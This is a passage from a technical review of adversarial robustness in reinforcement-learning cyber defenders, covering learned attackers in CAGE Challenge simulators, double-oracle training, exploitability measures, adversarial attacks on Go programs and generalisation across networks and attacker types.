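*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an adversary can be trained to defeat a learned policy in games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against many versions of its opponent, and a normal blocker beat it 47% of the time. The researchers then trained an adversarial blocker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long as the runner's training. This blocker won 86% of the time, although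 it never learned to stand up or block the runner and instead fell to the ground in contorted positions.

To find out why, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. Against the normal blocker, this raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%. But against the adversarial blocker, the runner now won 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the adversarial blocker's success, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time.

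The method didn't work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a robot loses if it falls over, the adversary did well against one victim but did worse than normal opponents against two others. It also did poorly when the robots had simpler bodies, which gave it fewer observations to manipulate. Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary that beat the improved runner by tripping it.

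An adversarial policy isn't necessarily a disguise, because its training rewards only winning. It may mislead the defender, attack more effectively without misleading anyone, or do some of both. The experiment with the hidden blocker is valuable because it separates these possibilities, which most work on network defence has not done.

### The Edinburgh study

For a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer trained an adversarial policy against a network defender in CAGE Challenge 2 with simulated users. Meijer first trained the defender for 4 million steps against the two active scripted attackers, then froze it. The adversarial policy trained for 600,000 steps against a passive defender, to learn how to get through the network, and for another 2 million against the frozen one. Its reward emphasised reaching and disrupting the critical server.

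Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the defender performed as follows:

| Attacker | Average score | Attacker gained full control of the critical server | Defender prevented disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (does nothing) | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker almost always took control of the server. The defender often stopped it from going further only by restoring the server at the last moment. With 150 steps per episode, the defender prevented disruption 49.4% of the time.

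From sample episodes, Meijer identified two things that the attacker had learned. The first was to create a diversion. After gaining a foothold close to the critical server, it would renew its attack on an ordinary workstation. The defender responded to the workstation, which gave the attacker another step to advance. The second was to vary its route, reaching its target through any of several servers, whereas the scripted attackers always used the same one. The diversion exploits the defender's habits and resembles the disguises that mix in other activity, although the added activity is openly hostile. The flexible route could simply be a better attack. Meijer didn't measure how much each contributed.

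This simulator reports most of the attacker's activity to the defender, so the failure probably came mainly from the policy rather than the detectors. But the thesis covers only one defender and one adversarial attacker, and the defender was not especially strong. Meijer says it would have placed about twelfth in the original competition, and leaves open whether the winning entries would be more or less vulnerable.

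### A stronger test in 2026

Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, tested two strong defenders. One was CardiffUni, which won CAGE Challenge 2 by training a specialist against each scripted attacker and choosing between the specialists with a hand-written rule. The other was KEEP, which uses a graph neural network, a type designed to work on computer networks of different shapes. The scripted attackers B-line and Meander never disrupted the critical server against either defender.

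Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against each defender, rewarding them for progress through the stages of an attack. In one version, the attacker could use only the original exploits, which the defender's monitoring detects 95% of the time. In another, these were replaced by a stealthy exploit that gives the same access but is detected only 10% of the time. This fits the definition of disguise well, although the stealth is just a detection rate set in a simulator, not a real procedure. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

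| Defender | Ordinary exploit | Stealthy exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | 66% | 72% |
| KEEP | 0% | 71% |
| KEEP after retraining | 0% | 8% |

CardiffUni failed even when nearly every exploit was visible to it, so the failure came from its policy. It used a rule to choose between two specialists, and perhaps neither was suited to an attacker that didn't behave like B-line or Meander. Potteiger and colleagues did not test that explanation.

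KEEP withstood the learned attacker until the detection rate fell. It then received less evidence, but it had also never learned to defend a network with so little. Retraining reduced the attacker's success from 71% to 8% while the detection rate stayed at 10%, so a better policy could manage with the evidence that remained. The defender could still set up decoys, for example, which raise an alert when an attacker tries to exploit them. The two kinds of failure can therefore occur together, and a low detection rate doesn't prove that a defender needs better sensors.

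Retraining made KEEP somewhat worse against the original attackers, and its score against B-line fell from −14.9 to −24.9. Potteiger and colleagues also tested the retrained defender only against the attacker it had practised on. A new attacker might well find another weakness, as happened with Gleave and colleagues' runner.

The attacker was also given the ability to flood machines with traffic. With that ability but no stealthy exploit, its success against KEEP was 43%. Flooding is a new capability, not a disguise, so deception does not explain every failure against a learned attacker.

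### How far to trust these experiments

The review of 66 papers by McFadden and colleagues helps in judging these results. Two-thirds of the papers did not adequately check how much performance varied between training runs, and 71% did not fully demonstrate that training had settled on a stable policy. More than half did not fully account for changing conditions, most often because they assumed other parties, such as the attacker, would never change. The review excluded work in which several agents learn together, so these figures don't describe all research on learned attackers and defenders.

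McFadden and colleagues recommend training at least five policies, and preferably twenty or more, before drawing conclusions about a method. Running one policy for 1,000 episodes, as Meijer did, measures that policy's score accurately but gives little evidence of what another training run would have produced. Wolk and colleagues acknowledge that their scores varied a lot with the random starting point. Potteiger and colleagues trained each attacker four times and reported the most successful one.

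One successful attacker is enough to prove that a particular defender has a weakness, and choosing the best of four attackers is reasonable for finding out how badly a defender can do. But neither is enough to estimate how often learned defenders have such weaknesses, or to say that one training method produces fewer of them.

Poor training can distort estimates of how well disguise works. A badly trained defender is easy to beat, which could make disguise look more powerful than it is. McFadden and colleagues trained twenty defenders with each of four groups of settings, and found that changing a single setting could drastically alter performance after 2.5 million steps. Disguise can also look too weak if the attacker is badly trained. When Potteiger and colleagues used the simulator's usual reward instead of their own, the learned attacker's success rate against CardiffUni was 3% instead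 of 66%, so a test with only the usual reward would have made CardiffUni look nearly secure.

The learned attackers also practised against the exact defender they would face, for millions of steps and without consequences, an advantage that real intruders may lack. Meijer suggests that an intruder could get such practice if a company sold the same trained defender to many customers. Otherwise, an intruder would have to learn from a few attempts on a working network, and might be caught. On the other hand, simulators often give defenders information that real sensors can't provide, so these experiments may understate how often an attack would go unnoticed.

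## What adversarial robustness does and does not guarantee

To show that a defender is secure, researchers would have to consider every attacker it might face, including ones nobody has built. In work on adversarial robustness, they make the task manageable by defining a set of attackers in advance and judging the defender by its worst result against any of them.

### The worst case over a stated set

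Let U(π, α) be the defender's expected result when it follows policy π and the attacker follows α. This could be the return in a simulator or the probability of stopping the attack. Let T be the *threat set*, the attacker behaviours under consideration. The robustness of π is

min over α in T of U(π, α)

and the most robust defender is the one that solves the max-min problem:

max over π of [ min over α in T of U(π, α) ]

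The order of the two operations means that the defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker then picks whatever works best against it. This is a cautious assumption, since a real intruder may know little about the defender, but it suits defenders that cannot keep learning once they are in use. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) expect such defenders to be common.

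Adding attackers to T can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a claim of robustness means little without its threat set. Testing a defender only on B-line and Meander, the two active scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2, gives its worst result against those two attackers. To cover disguise, T would have to include every variant of an attack that does the same harm, but a simulator contains only the variants its designers thought of. The guarantee also depends on U. If the simulator overstates how often the sensors detect an exploit, the real worst case is lower than the calculated one, even for an attacker in T.

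### Two defenders and two attacks

Suppose an organisation has two trained defenders, and the attacker can use a plain attack or a disguised one. The table gives each defender's probability of stopping each attack.

| Defender | Plain attack | Disguised attack | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A a quarter of the time, otherwise B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

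The last row shows the result of choosing a defender at random at the start of each episode. If the organisation uses A with probability p, it stops the plain attack with probability 0.5 + 0.4p and the disguised one with probability 0.7 − 0.4p. As p rises, the organisation stops the plain attack more often but the disguised one less often, so the worst-case probability is highest when the two are equal, at p = 0.25. The random mixture then guarantees 0.6, more than either defender guarantees alone.

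The attacker can likewise hold both A and B to 0.6 by using each attack half the time. Each side is then playing a *best response*, meaning that it cannot gain by changing its strategy alone, and such a pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. The minmax theorem, which Palmer, Swaby and colleagues use as their starting point, covers finite zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If both sides may randomise in such a game, the most that the defender can guarantee equals the least that the attacker can hold it to. Without randomising, the defender here could guarantee only 0.5, and the attacker could hold it only to 0.7.

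The guarantee of 0.6 assumes that the intruder doesn't know which defender is running. An intruder that could find out by probing would use the disguised attack against A and the plain one against B, and the mixture would stop it with probability 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.45. The organisation would then do better to use B all the time. Probing before choosing an attack is in effect a third strategy, which the threat set didn't include.

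Preparing for the worst case can also mean stopping fewer attacks overall when the worst case is rare. If 95% of attacks are plain, A alone stops 87% of all attacks, while the mixture stops 60%.

### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* is how much an opponent can gain by switching to its best response. Palmer and colleagues calculate it for a defender π as

U_att(π, α′) − U_att(π, α)

where U_att is the attacker's result, α is what the attacker does now and α′ is the best response that training has found. If the organisation uses A and the attacker uses the plain attack, switching to the disguise gains the attacker 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Against the equilibrium mixture, switching gains nothing.

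*Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (McDonald, 2023) instead compares the defender's worst result with the best guarantee available. By this measure, A has an exploitability of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and B has one of 0.1. Readers of published figures need to know which measure was used, because Palmer and colleagues' formula gives A an exploitability of zero if the attacker is already using the disguise, even though A is still a poor choice.

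Attackers and defenders don't always value the same things, so a real contest may not be zero-sum. In CAGE Challenge 2, for example, the defender loses a point for restoring a machine, but the attacker need not benefit. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore lets each side have its own payoffs. Low exploitability then limits how much the attacker can gain by switching strategies, but not necessarily how much the defender can lose. An attacker willing to accept a worse result for itself might still do more damage than it would at equilibrium.

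### The double-oracle algorithm

*Adversarial training* means training a defender on attacks chosen or built to defeat it. The obvious method, in which each side responds to the other's latest strategy, never settles in the game above. The attacker answers A with the disguise, the defender answers the disguise with B, the attacker answers B with the plain attack, and the defender goes back to A. McDonald calls this a strategic cycle and tries to avoid it by training each new policy against a range of earlier opponents.

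The *double-oracle algorithm* also keeps earlier policies, and uses the equilibrium to decide how much weight each should get. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, describe its steps for an attacker and a defender:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies collected so far. This gives each side a mixture.
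2. For each side, find a best response to the other side's mixture, searching all possible policies.
3. Add any new best responses to the collection and repeat. If there are none, stop.

For example, the algorithm can start with defender A and the plain attack. A is already the best defence against the plain attack, but the attacker's best response to A is the disguise, so the algorithm adds the disguise to the collection. With A as the only defender, the attacker now always uses the disguise, and the guarantee is 0.3. The algorithm then adds B, the defender's best response to the disguise. The equilibrium is now the mixture that guarantees 0.6, and the algorithm stops because neither side can improve on it.

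Suppose the attacker discovers a second disguise, which A and B each stop with probability 0.2. The guarantee falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although neither defender has changed. Reweighting A and B can't raise it, so raising it requires a new defender. Suppose training produces a defender C that stops the new disguise with probability 0.8 and each of the other two attacks with probability 0.4. The best mixture then uses A an eighth of the time, B three-eighths and C half, and guarantees 0.5. Such a C may not exist if the second disguise looks too much like ordinary use.

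With exact best responses and a finite set of policies, the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium of the full game. But the set of possible network-defence policies is far too large to search completely. An early workaround, described in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) for defenders that keep changing a system's configuration, was to train the responses by reinforcement learning. Most later work does the same, usually under the name policy-space response oracles. The best responses are then only approximate, so the guarantee is weaker. Palmer and colleagues describe it as assurance against a "resource bounded worst case opponent", meaning the worst attacker that can be found with a given amount of computing.

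### Where the approximations enter

Each step of the algorithm can introduce errors. Solving the restricted game takes milliseconds, but its inputs come from simulation. Twenty defenders and 20 attackers make 400 pairings, so running 1,000 episodes of each takes 400,000 episodes. Adding one policy to each side creates another 41 pairings.

Researchers therefore have to work with estimates. Lanier and colleagues build on an earlier result that if no estimate is wrong by more than τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by leaving the calculated equilibrium. In the worked game, errors of up to 0.05 could leave a gain of up to 0.1 undetected. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter limit by weighting each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses the policy concerned. Their limits were four to six times tighter on three artificial games. They also use this idea to choose which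 pairings to simulate. When they could run very few simulations, their method found less exploitable equilibria than competing methods on two cyber-defence simulators. However, the limits apply only to policies already in the collection, so they give no protection against an attacker that training never produced.

Finding best responses is the more serious difficulty. *CyGym* (2025), which introduced one of those two simulators, describes a game in which a player can act on any subset of the network's devices at each step. Even a network of 13 devices has 8,192 subsets, and the player must also choose what to do to each device. Lanier and Vorobeychik reduce the search by learning to rank devices and considering only the most promising few, which makes training practical on networks of 20,000 devices. They prove that if a player loses at most ε at each decision because of this restriction,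 the overall loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that bound is 100ε, so small losses at every step can leave a supposed best response well short of the best.

### The UK exploitability results

*AI vs. AI*, a poster by Miles on the UK's defence research programme on autonomous cyber defence, reports tests of a double-oracle method developed by BAE Systems. In CAGE Challenge 2, with attackers trained by deep reinforcement learning, the defender's exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In another simulator, PrimAITE, the attackers came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best candidates, and exploitability fell by 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

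If the first result uses the challenge's ordinary scoring, the initial weakness of 39.52 points was substantial, equal to about the penalty for four disruptions of the critical server. Miles defines exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current behaviour to the best response found, and describes the final figure of −12.50 as "red unable to win". But true exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker could carry on as before and gain exactly zero. Apart from noise in the scores, −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers already in the collection, so the search fell at least 12.5 points short of a true best response. The result still shows that an attacker trained in the same general way no longer found an improvement, but the poster's "132% reduction" doesn't mean that the defender is more than completely secure.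 The poster doesn't give the number of training runs or the variation between them.

Palmer and colleagues describe the method in more detail and apply it to CAGE Challenges 2 and 4. In each round, they train responses with several learning methods instead of one and add them all to the collection. This reduces the risk that one badly suited method makes the defender look secure. They find that the resulting defenders are robust to learning attackers, which struggled to find new successful tactics, techniques and procedures.

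They also changed the reward to speed up the search. In these networks, the large penalties come late in an attack, long after the actions that made them possible, so a learner has little to go on at first. Palmer and colleagues add

F = τ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Here Φ estimates how promising a state is, using what earlier policies learned, and τ sets the size of the bonus. When one adds up these bonuses over an episode, with the usual discounting, the terms in the middle cancel, leaving only the values of Φ at the beginning and the end. The policy has no influence over the beginning, and the end has almost no weight in a long episode. The bonuses can therefore guide learning without changing which policy is best. In their experiments, this sometimes produced significantly stronger defenders.

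To save time, they started new policies from ones they had already trained. In CAGE Challenge 2 this wasn't enough for the process to settle, and they needed further full rounds in which the attackers started from random networks. An attacker that starts from an old one may keep exploring similar strategies, so a search that uses only such attackers could stop too early.

### Other evaluations of cyber defenders

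*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reports a real experiment similar to the worked game. The experiment tested three trained defenders against three kinds of attacker and counted the steps before the attacker first did serious damage. The table gives the 95th percentile of that count, so higher is better for the defender.

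| Defender | Baseline attacker | Stealthy attacker | Aggressive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Proactive, version 1 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Proactive, version 2 | 11 | 18 | 15 |

No defender was best against all three attackers. The researchers suggest using the baseline defender against the baseline attacker and version 2 against the other two. They call this a mixed strategy, but it requires recognising the attacker, which a game-theoretic mixed strategy does not. The best mixture can't be calculated from the table because it reports 95th percentiles, and the 95th percentile of a mixture is not generally the average of the separate percentiles. The 95th percentile also describes the defenders' better episodes, whereas a test of robustness would measure the worse ones.

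*PoolFlip* (2025) uses a much more abstract setting, based on a game in which two players compete for control of a resource. Defenders trained with policy-space response oracles coped with a wider set of evolving attackers. This supports the general approach, but the setting has little of the detail that an attacker could use to disguise an intrusion.

### New attacker actions

Potteiger and colleagues' October 2026 experiments match the point in the worked game when the attacker discovers a new disguise. Nobody knew in advance how best to use the stealthy exploit or the flooding, so the researchers had to train an attacker before they could retrain the defender.

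The attacker's rewards for progress came from a *behaviour tree*, a plan that divides the attack into stages. When flooding was available, the first stage was to flood at least three machines as a distraction. Later stages were to move from the workstations to the servers, reach the critical server and disrupt it repeatedly. KEEP was then retrained against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. The table shows KEEP's average score over 1,000 episodes and, in brackets, the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server.

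| New actions | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander, so retraining lowered its scores against familiar attackers by a few points and raised its score against the new one by hundreds. This is strong evidence that a defender can adapt to a particular new attack. But the experiment covers only one attacker response and one defender response in the double-oracle algorithm. KEEP's worst score after retraining, −55.2, is its guarantee over a threat set of just three attackers. Estimating its exploitability would require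 training another attacker against the retrained KEEP.

### When the search finds no winning attacker

If such an attacker failed, it might be because KEEP had no weakness left, or because the attacker hadn't learned to find one. The choice of reward made as much difference against the original KEEP as it had against CardiffUni. With the flooding action, an attacker trained on the simulator's usual reward never disrupted the critical server, while the one trained with the behaviour tree did so 43% of the time.

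Even the better search did not find the attacker that disrupts the server most often. An attacker with both new actions can ignore flooding and do whatever an attacker with only the stealthy exploit would do, so the best attacker with both must disrupt the server at least as often. The trained attacker with both disrupted it 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the one with only the stealthy exploit. It did more damage overall, as KEEP's score shows, but its disruption rate was at least eight percentage points below the best possible.

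Repeating the training helps to a limited extent. If a method finds a winning attacker in a fraction s of its runs, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, four failures rule out only success rates above about 53%, and twenty failures lower that bound to about 14%. The bound applies only to the method used, so repeated runs couldn't have revealed that a different reward would raise the attacker's success from 0% to 43%.

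### Lessons from Go

Researchers have tested this problem most thoroughly in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although they lost to amateur human players. Training them took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the attacking program then captures.

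Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already tried adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games, using only a slight variation on its old attack. That training took 8% of the computation used for the defence.

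Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program nearly always beat the earlier attackers when it could search ahead properly, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games against it. Finally, they replaced the program's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. This version lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. Most of the successful attacks on all three defences were versions of the ring attack, which human players easily learn to avoid.

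Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in a computer network. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and the threat set is every legal way to play. In a network, the defender sees only traces of the attack, and nobody can list all the ways to carry it out. The ring attack is also a useful comparison for disguised attacks, because the defended Go programs had learned to recognise particular versions of it rather than what those versions had in common.

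The comparison with Go is limited because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and none of the defences was a double-oracle mixture, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a promising alternative. The attackers could also query KataGo's neural network directly, which few intruders could do with a cyber defender.

### What a costly failed search is worth

A serious but failed attempt to find a successful attack is still evidence of robustness. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computing needed to train a successful attacker, which gives defenders something to improve even when they can't rule out every attack. Whether the nine-round defence made attacks harder depended heavily on how much search the program used. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program used a moderate amount of search won only 4% when the program used eight times as much,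 and further training hardly helped. With less search, however, attackers learned to beat the defended program sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended one.

An equivalent claim for a network defender would specify the attacker's available actions, the training methods and rewards, the number and length of runs, and the best result any attacker achieved. Another researcher can check and try to beat a claim such as "No attacker succeeded in twenty runs of ten million steps, using three different rewards." Such a claim also gives some idea of how much practice an intruder might need.

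But an attacker may need to do the search only once. The Go attacks also worked against programs they hadn't been trained on, and human experts learned to reproduce them. An intruder who found a weakness in a widely sold defender could likewise reuse it or pass it on. Once an attack is known, though, training a defender to resist it takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. How well the difficulty of finding an attack protects a network may therefore depend on how soon its owners notice that someone has found one and how quickly they can retrain the defender.

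## What it means for a defender to generalise across tasks

Retraining a defender against a new attack helps only after somebody has found that attack. A defender trained on enough different problems might cope with a new attack without retraining, and several researchers hope to use this approach to protect networks from changing attackers. Whether it would also protect networks from disguised attacks depends on what the defender generalises over, and on whether its average or worst-case performance matters.

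### Average performance on unfamiliar tasks

A *task* is one defence problem: a network, its users, an attacker's behaviour and the defender's goals. The *task universe* is the set of tasks from which researchers draw the training and test tasks. Suppose they draw them with probability distribution D, and let U(π, t) be the expected result of policy π on task t. The policy's *cross-task generalisation* is

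G(π) = average of U(π, t) over tasks t drawn from D that π did not meet in training

Robustness, by contrast, is a minimum over a threat set.

Many evaluations don't measure G. Nyberg and colleagues describe the common practice of "singleton" testing, in which a policy is trained and tested on the same problem. This can confirm that the policy has learned the problem, but doesn't show how it responds to a change. They also note that the best policy for a collection of problems isn't necessarily the best for each one. A defender may therefore have to give up some performance on familiar tasks to do better on unfamiliar ones.

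The definition leaves the choice of D to the experimenter. A defender can have a high G because it has learned something general, or just because the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks.

### Networks, goals and attackers

A defender can generalise across networks, defence goals or attacker behaviours. It generalises across networks if it copes with machines and connections it hasn't encountered, and across goals if it adapts when, for example, keeping a service running becomes more important than keeping data secret. Disguising an attack changes the attacker's behaviour but not the network or the defender's goals, so only generalisation across attacker behaviours directly helps against disguise. Training on many networks might still help indirectly, by making the defender less reliant on the quirks of one.

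An attacker with a new target or a new route is unfamiliar but not necessarily disguised, since it may still take familiar actions that leave familiar traces. An experiment that tests resistance to disguise has to change the traces while preserving the harm, and most of the experiments below don't do this.

### Why a good average is not resistance

Suppose a defender faces 100 disguised variants of one attack. It stops 98 of them with probability 0.95 and the other two with probability 0.10, so its average success rate is (98 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10)/100 = 0.933. An attacker who can find the two weak variants will use one of them, and the defender will then stop the attack only 10% of the time.

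Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A test on 20 random variants leaves out both weak ones about 64% of the time, and the defender then appears to stop 95% of attacks. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the defender has an even chance of finding a weak variant within about 30 random tries.

A high average limits how many variants the defender can handle badly, but not how badly it does on those few. With an average failure rate of 0.067, at most seven of the 100 variants can have a failure rate of 0.9 or more.

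The average is also informative if attackers choose variants in roughly the proportions used in the test. If U lies between 0 and 1 and attackers choose variants with distribution Q, the defender's average against them is at least G(π) − TV(D, Q), where TV is the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.1, the defender in the example still stops at least 83% of attacks. An attacker who uses only the two weak variants is at a distance of 0.98, where the bound guarantees nothing. G is therefore a reasonable measure against criminals who use the same methods on thousands of networks without studying any one defender, but a poor one against an intruder who studies the defender.

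Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, report a good average with a few terrible results in an experiment that varied the network. They trained a defender on random networks of 40 machines and tested it on 1,000 random networks of ten. The score is in effect the percentage of machines that the attacker did not control, averaged over the episode. The mean was 92.8, and about three-quarters of the episodes scored 93 or more, but the worst scored 16.1. The mean and spread together suggest that about ten episodes were that bad. In the other eight combinations of training and test size, no episode scored below 91. The attacker picked its targets at random, so it was not looking for the defender's weak points.

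### The argument from variety

Papers on general-purpose defenders seldom spell out why generalisation should give resistance to disguise. The argument seems to need three premises:

1. Disguised variants of a known attack lie in or near the task universe.
2. Training on varied tasks teaches a defender to rely on features tied to the attack's effect.
3. Those features survive disguise.

If all three are true, a defender that has trained on enough variety should recognise a disguised attack it has never met.

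**Disguises lie near the training tasks.** One argument for this premise is that a disguised attack has to keep working, which limits what the attacker can change. Designers can also create variety by combining features. With ten procedures, ten timings and ten levels of ordinary-looking activity, a simulator can generate 1,000 variants that nobody had to design individually. Real attackers also have a lot in common. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) notes that their tactics, techniques and procedures may overlap considerably even when their objectives differ.

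A task can be near the training tasks in the simulator and still defeat the defender. The stealthy exploit that Potteiger and colleagues added changes only a detection rate, yet it was enough to defeat KEEP. If KEEP had trained with detection rates anywhere between 10% and 95%, the stealthy exploit would have fallen within the task universe. Designers can include such variation only if they know what an attacker can vary, and Potteiger and colleagues point out that earlier work on adaptable defenders assumed a fixed set of attacker capabilities.

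**A modest amount of the right variety can change what a defender learns.** In the earlier example of scanning and remote sessions, scanning scores 0.98 and an unexpected session 0.85, measured by detection rate minus false-alarm rate, so a defender that relies on one clue relies on scanning. If a fraction q of the training attacks instead use a quiet method, with scanning no more common than in ordinary use, the score for scanning falls to 0.98(1 − q), while the score for the session stays the same. Once q exceeds about 13%, the session is the better clue, and the defender would rely on it instead.

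But this kind of training only stops the defender from relying on features that someone thought to vary. If every training attack opens its session in the same way, the defender may learn to recognise the opening instead of the session itself. A large enough policy can also learn a separate response to each variant without learning what the variants have in common, as the defended Go programs seem to have done with the ring attack.

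Some steps are part of an attack however it is disguised. An intruder who wants to control a server must at some point gain access to it, and one who wants data must move it. A defender that watches for these steps should therefore be hard to fool.

An attacker who can't avoid a step may still hide it from the defender. Gaining access to a machine is essential to the attack, but the stealthy exploit usually hid it from KEEP. Retraining restored most of KEEP's protection, so other evidence of the attack must have survived. In other cases, the evidence may survive but be of little use. A copy of a database leaving the network may look like a backup, and by the time a critical server fails, it is too late to prevent the damage.

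Even if all three premises are usually true, an attacker will look for the exceptions. A defender that has learned the right features for 98 of 100 variants may still fail on the other two.

### Defenders that move between networks

Generalisation across computer networks has the best evidence. An ordinary neural network has a fixed set of inputs, each reserved for one machine, so it can't accept another machine and may perform badly if two machines swap places. *Graph-based* and *entity-based* agents apply the same calculation to every machine and combine the results. A graph-based agent passes information between connected machines, while an entity-based agent treats the network as a list of objects and learns how they relate. Both can run on networks of different sizes.

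In Symes Thompson and colleagues' experiments in Yawning Titan, ordinary neural networks struggled to learn when the layout changed every episode. Entity-based agents came close to the maximum score and, apart from the bad episodes described above, did almost as well on network sizes they hadn't trained on. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, tested a graph-based agent in CAGE Challenge 2 while adding and removing workstations. Its median scores were close to those of agents trained on each network separately, but its worst results were further from the median on some altered networks. Both studies kept the attacker's behaviour fixed.

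In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull trained one graph-based agent and used copies of it to defend all five segments of the CAGE Challenge 4 network. This cut losses by 69% relative to no defence, compared with 58% for standard agents trained separately for each segment. Sharing experience improved the defence, but the average score of −2,048 was still far below the roughly −190 that KEEP scores in the same challenge. The agent decides which machine to clean by counting the kinds of alert each one has raised. It would rank a machine whose attacker raised no alerts among the least compromised, so being able to move between networks would not help it against that attacker.

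Rice and colleagues found a hint that training on varied networks takes time to help. They trained one copy of KEEP on a single network layout and another on fresh layouts. The single-layout copy led at every checkpoint until the last, where it finished 70.4 points behind. But they made this comparison from only one random starting point. When they trained KEEP in full from three, its final average ranged from about −190 to −317, so the gap could be due to chance.

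The clearest evidence that generalising across networks doesn't protect against disguise comes from KEEP, a graph-based agent that the stealthy exploit defeated without any change to the network. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, all the learned policies could accept new machines without retraining, so practice with unreliable alerts mattered more than this flexibility.

Researchers have studied generalisation across defence goals much less. CAGE Challenge 4 varies the goals a little, because different parts of the network become critical in different phases of an episode. Dudman and Bull's agents could observe the phase and analysed machines less often in later phases, although their training rewards did not depend on the phase. This does not show that the change suited the new goal.

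### Training against attackers with different aims

Galinkin and colleagues set out to train a defender that doesn't depend on the type of attacker. They added two types of attacker to Yawning Titan. The ransomware attacker's goal is to control at least 80% of the network. The goal of the other, which they call an advanced persistent threat (APT, a patient and well-resourced intruder), is to get data from one valuable machine. Both have the same five actions: an ordinary attack, an attack that succeeds on any machine, moving to another machine, waiting, and ending the game to collect the reward.

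The defender receives alerts that catch 60% of the attacker's activity and wrongly flag 10% of harmless activity. It can scan, isolate, reconnect or restore machines, make them harder to attack, or do nothing. It earns 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker and loses points for the actions it takes.

Attackers and defenders trained together for 3,500 steps in four arrangements. One defender trained only against the ransomware attacker and another only against the APT. An "alternating" defender and a "hierarchical" defender each trained against one or the other at random. The hierarchical defender had two sub-policies and a manager that chose between them. The researchers then tested each defender against both types of attacker on random networks of 50 machines.

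The two defenders trained against both attackers had the highest average win rates, 17.6% for the hierarchical defender and 17.25% for the alternating one. The highest win rate in any pairing was 31%, for the alternating defender against ransomware, which implies that it won only about 3.5% of its games against the APT. No defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT, including the one trained only against it.

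The choice of average changes which defender looks best. The hierarchical defender has the highest mean reward, at 383, but the alternating defender has the highest interquartile mean (−326 to −370), which discards the best and worst quarters of the results. The defenders lost most games, and a few wins worth thousands of points raised the ordinary mean. An organisation that needs reliable protection should probably give more weight to the interquartile mean.

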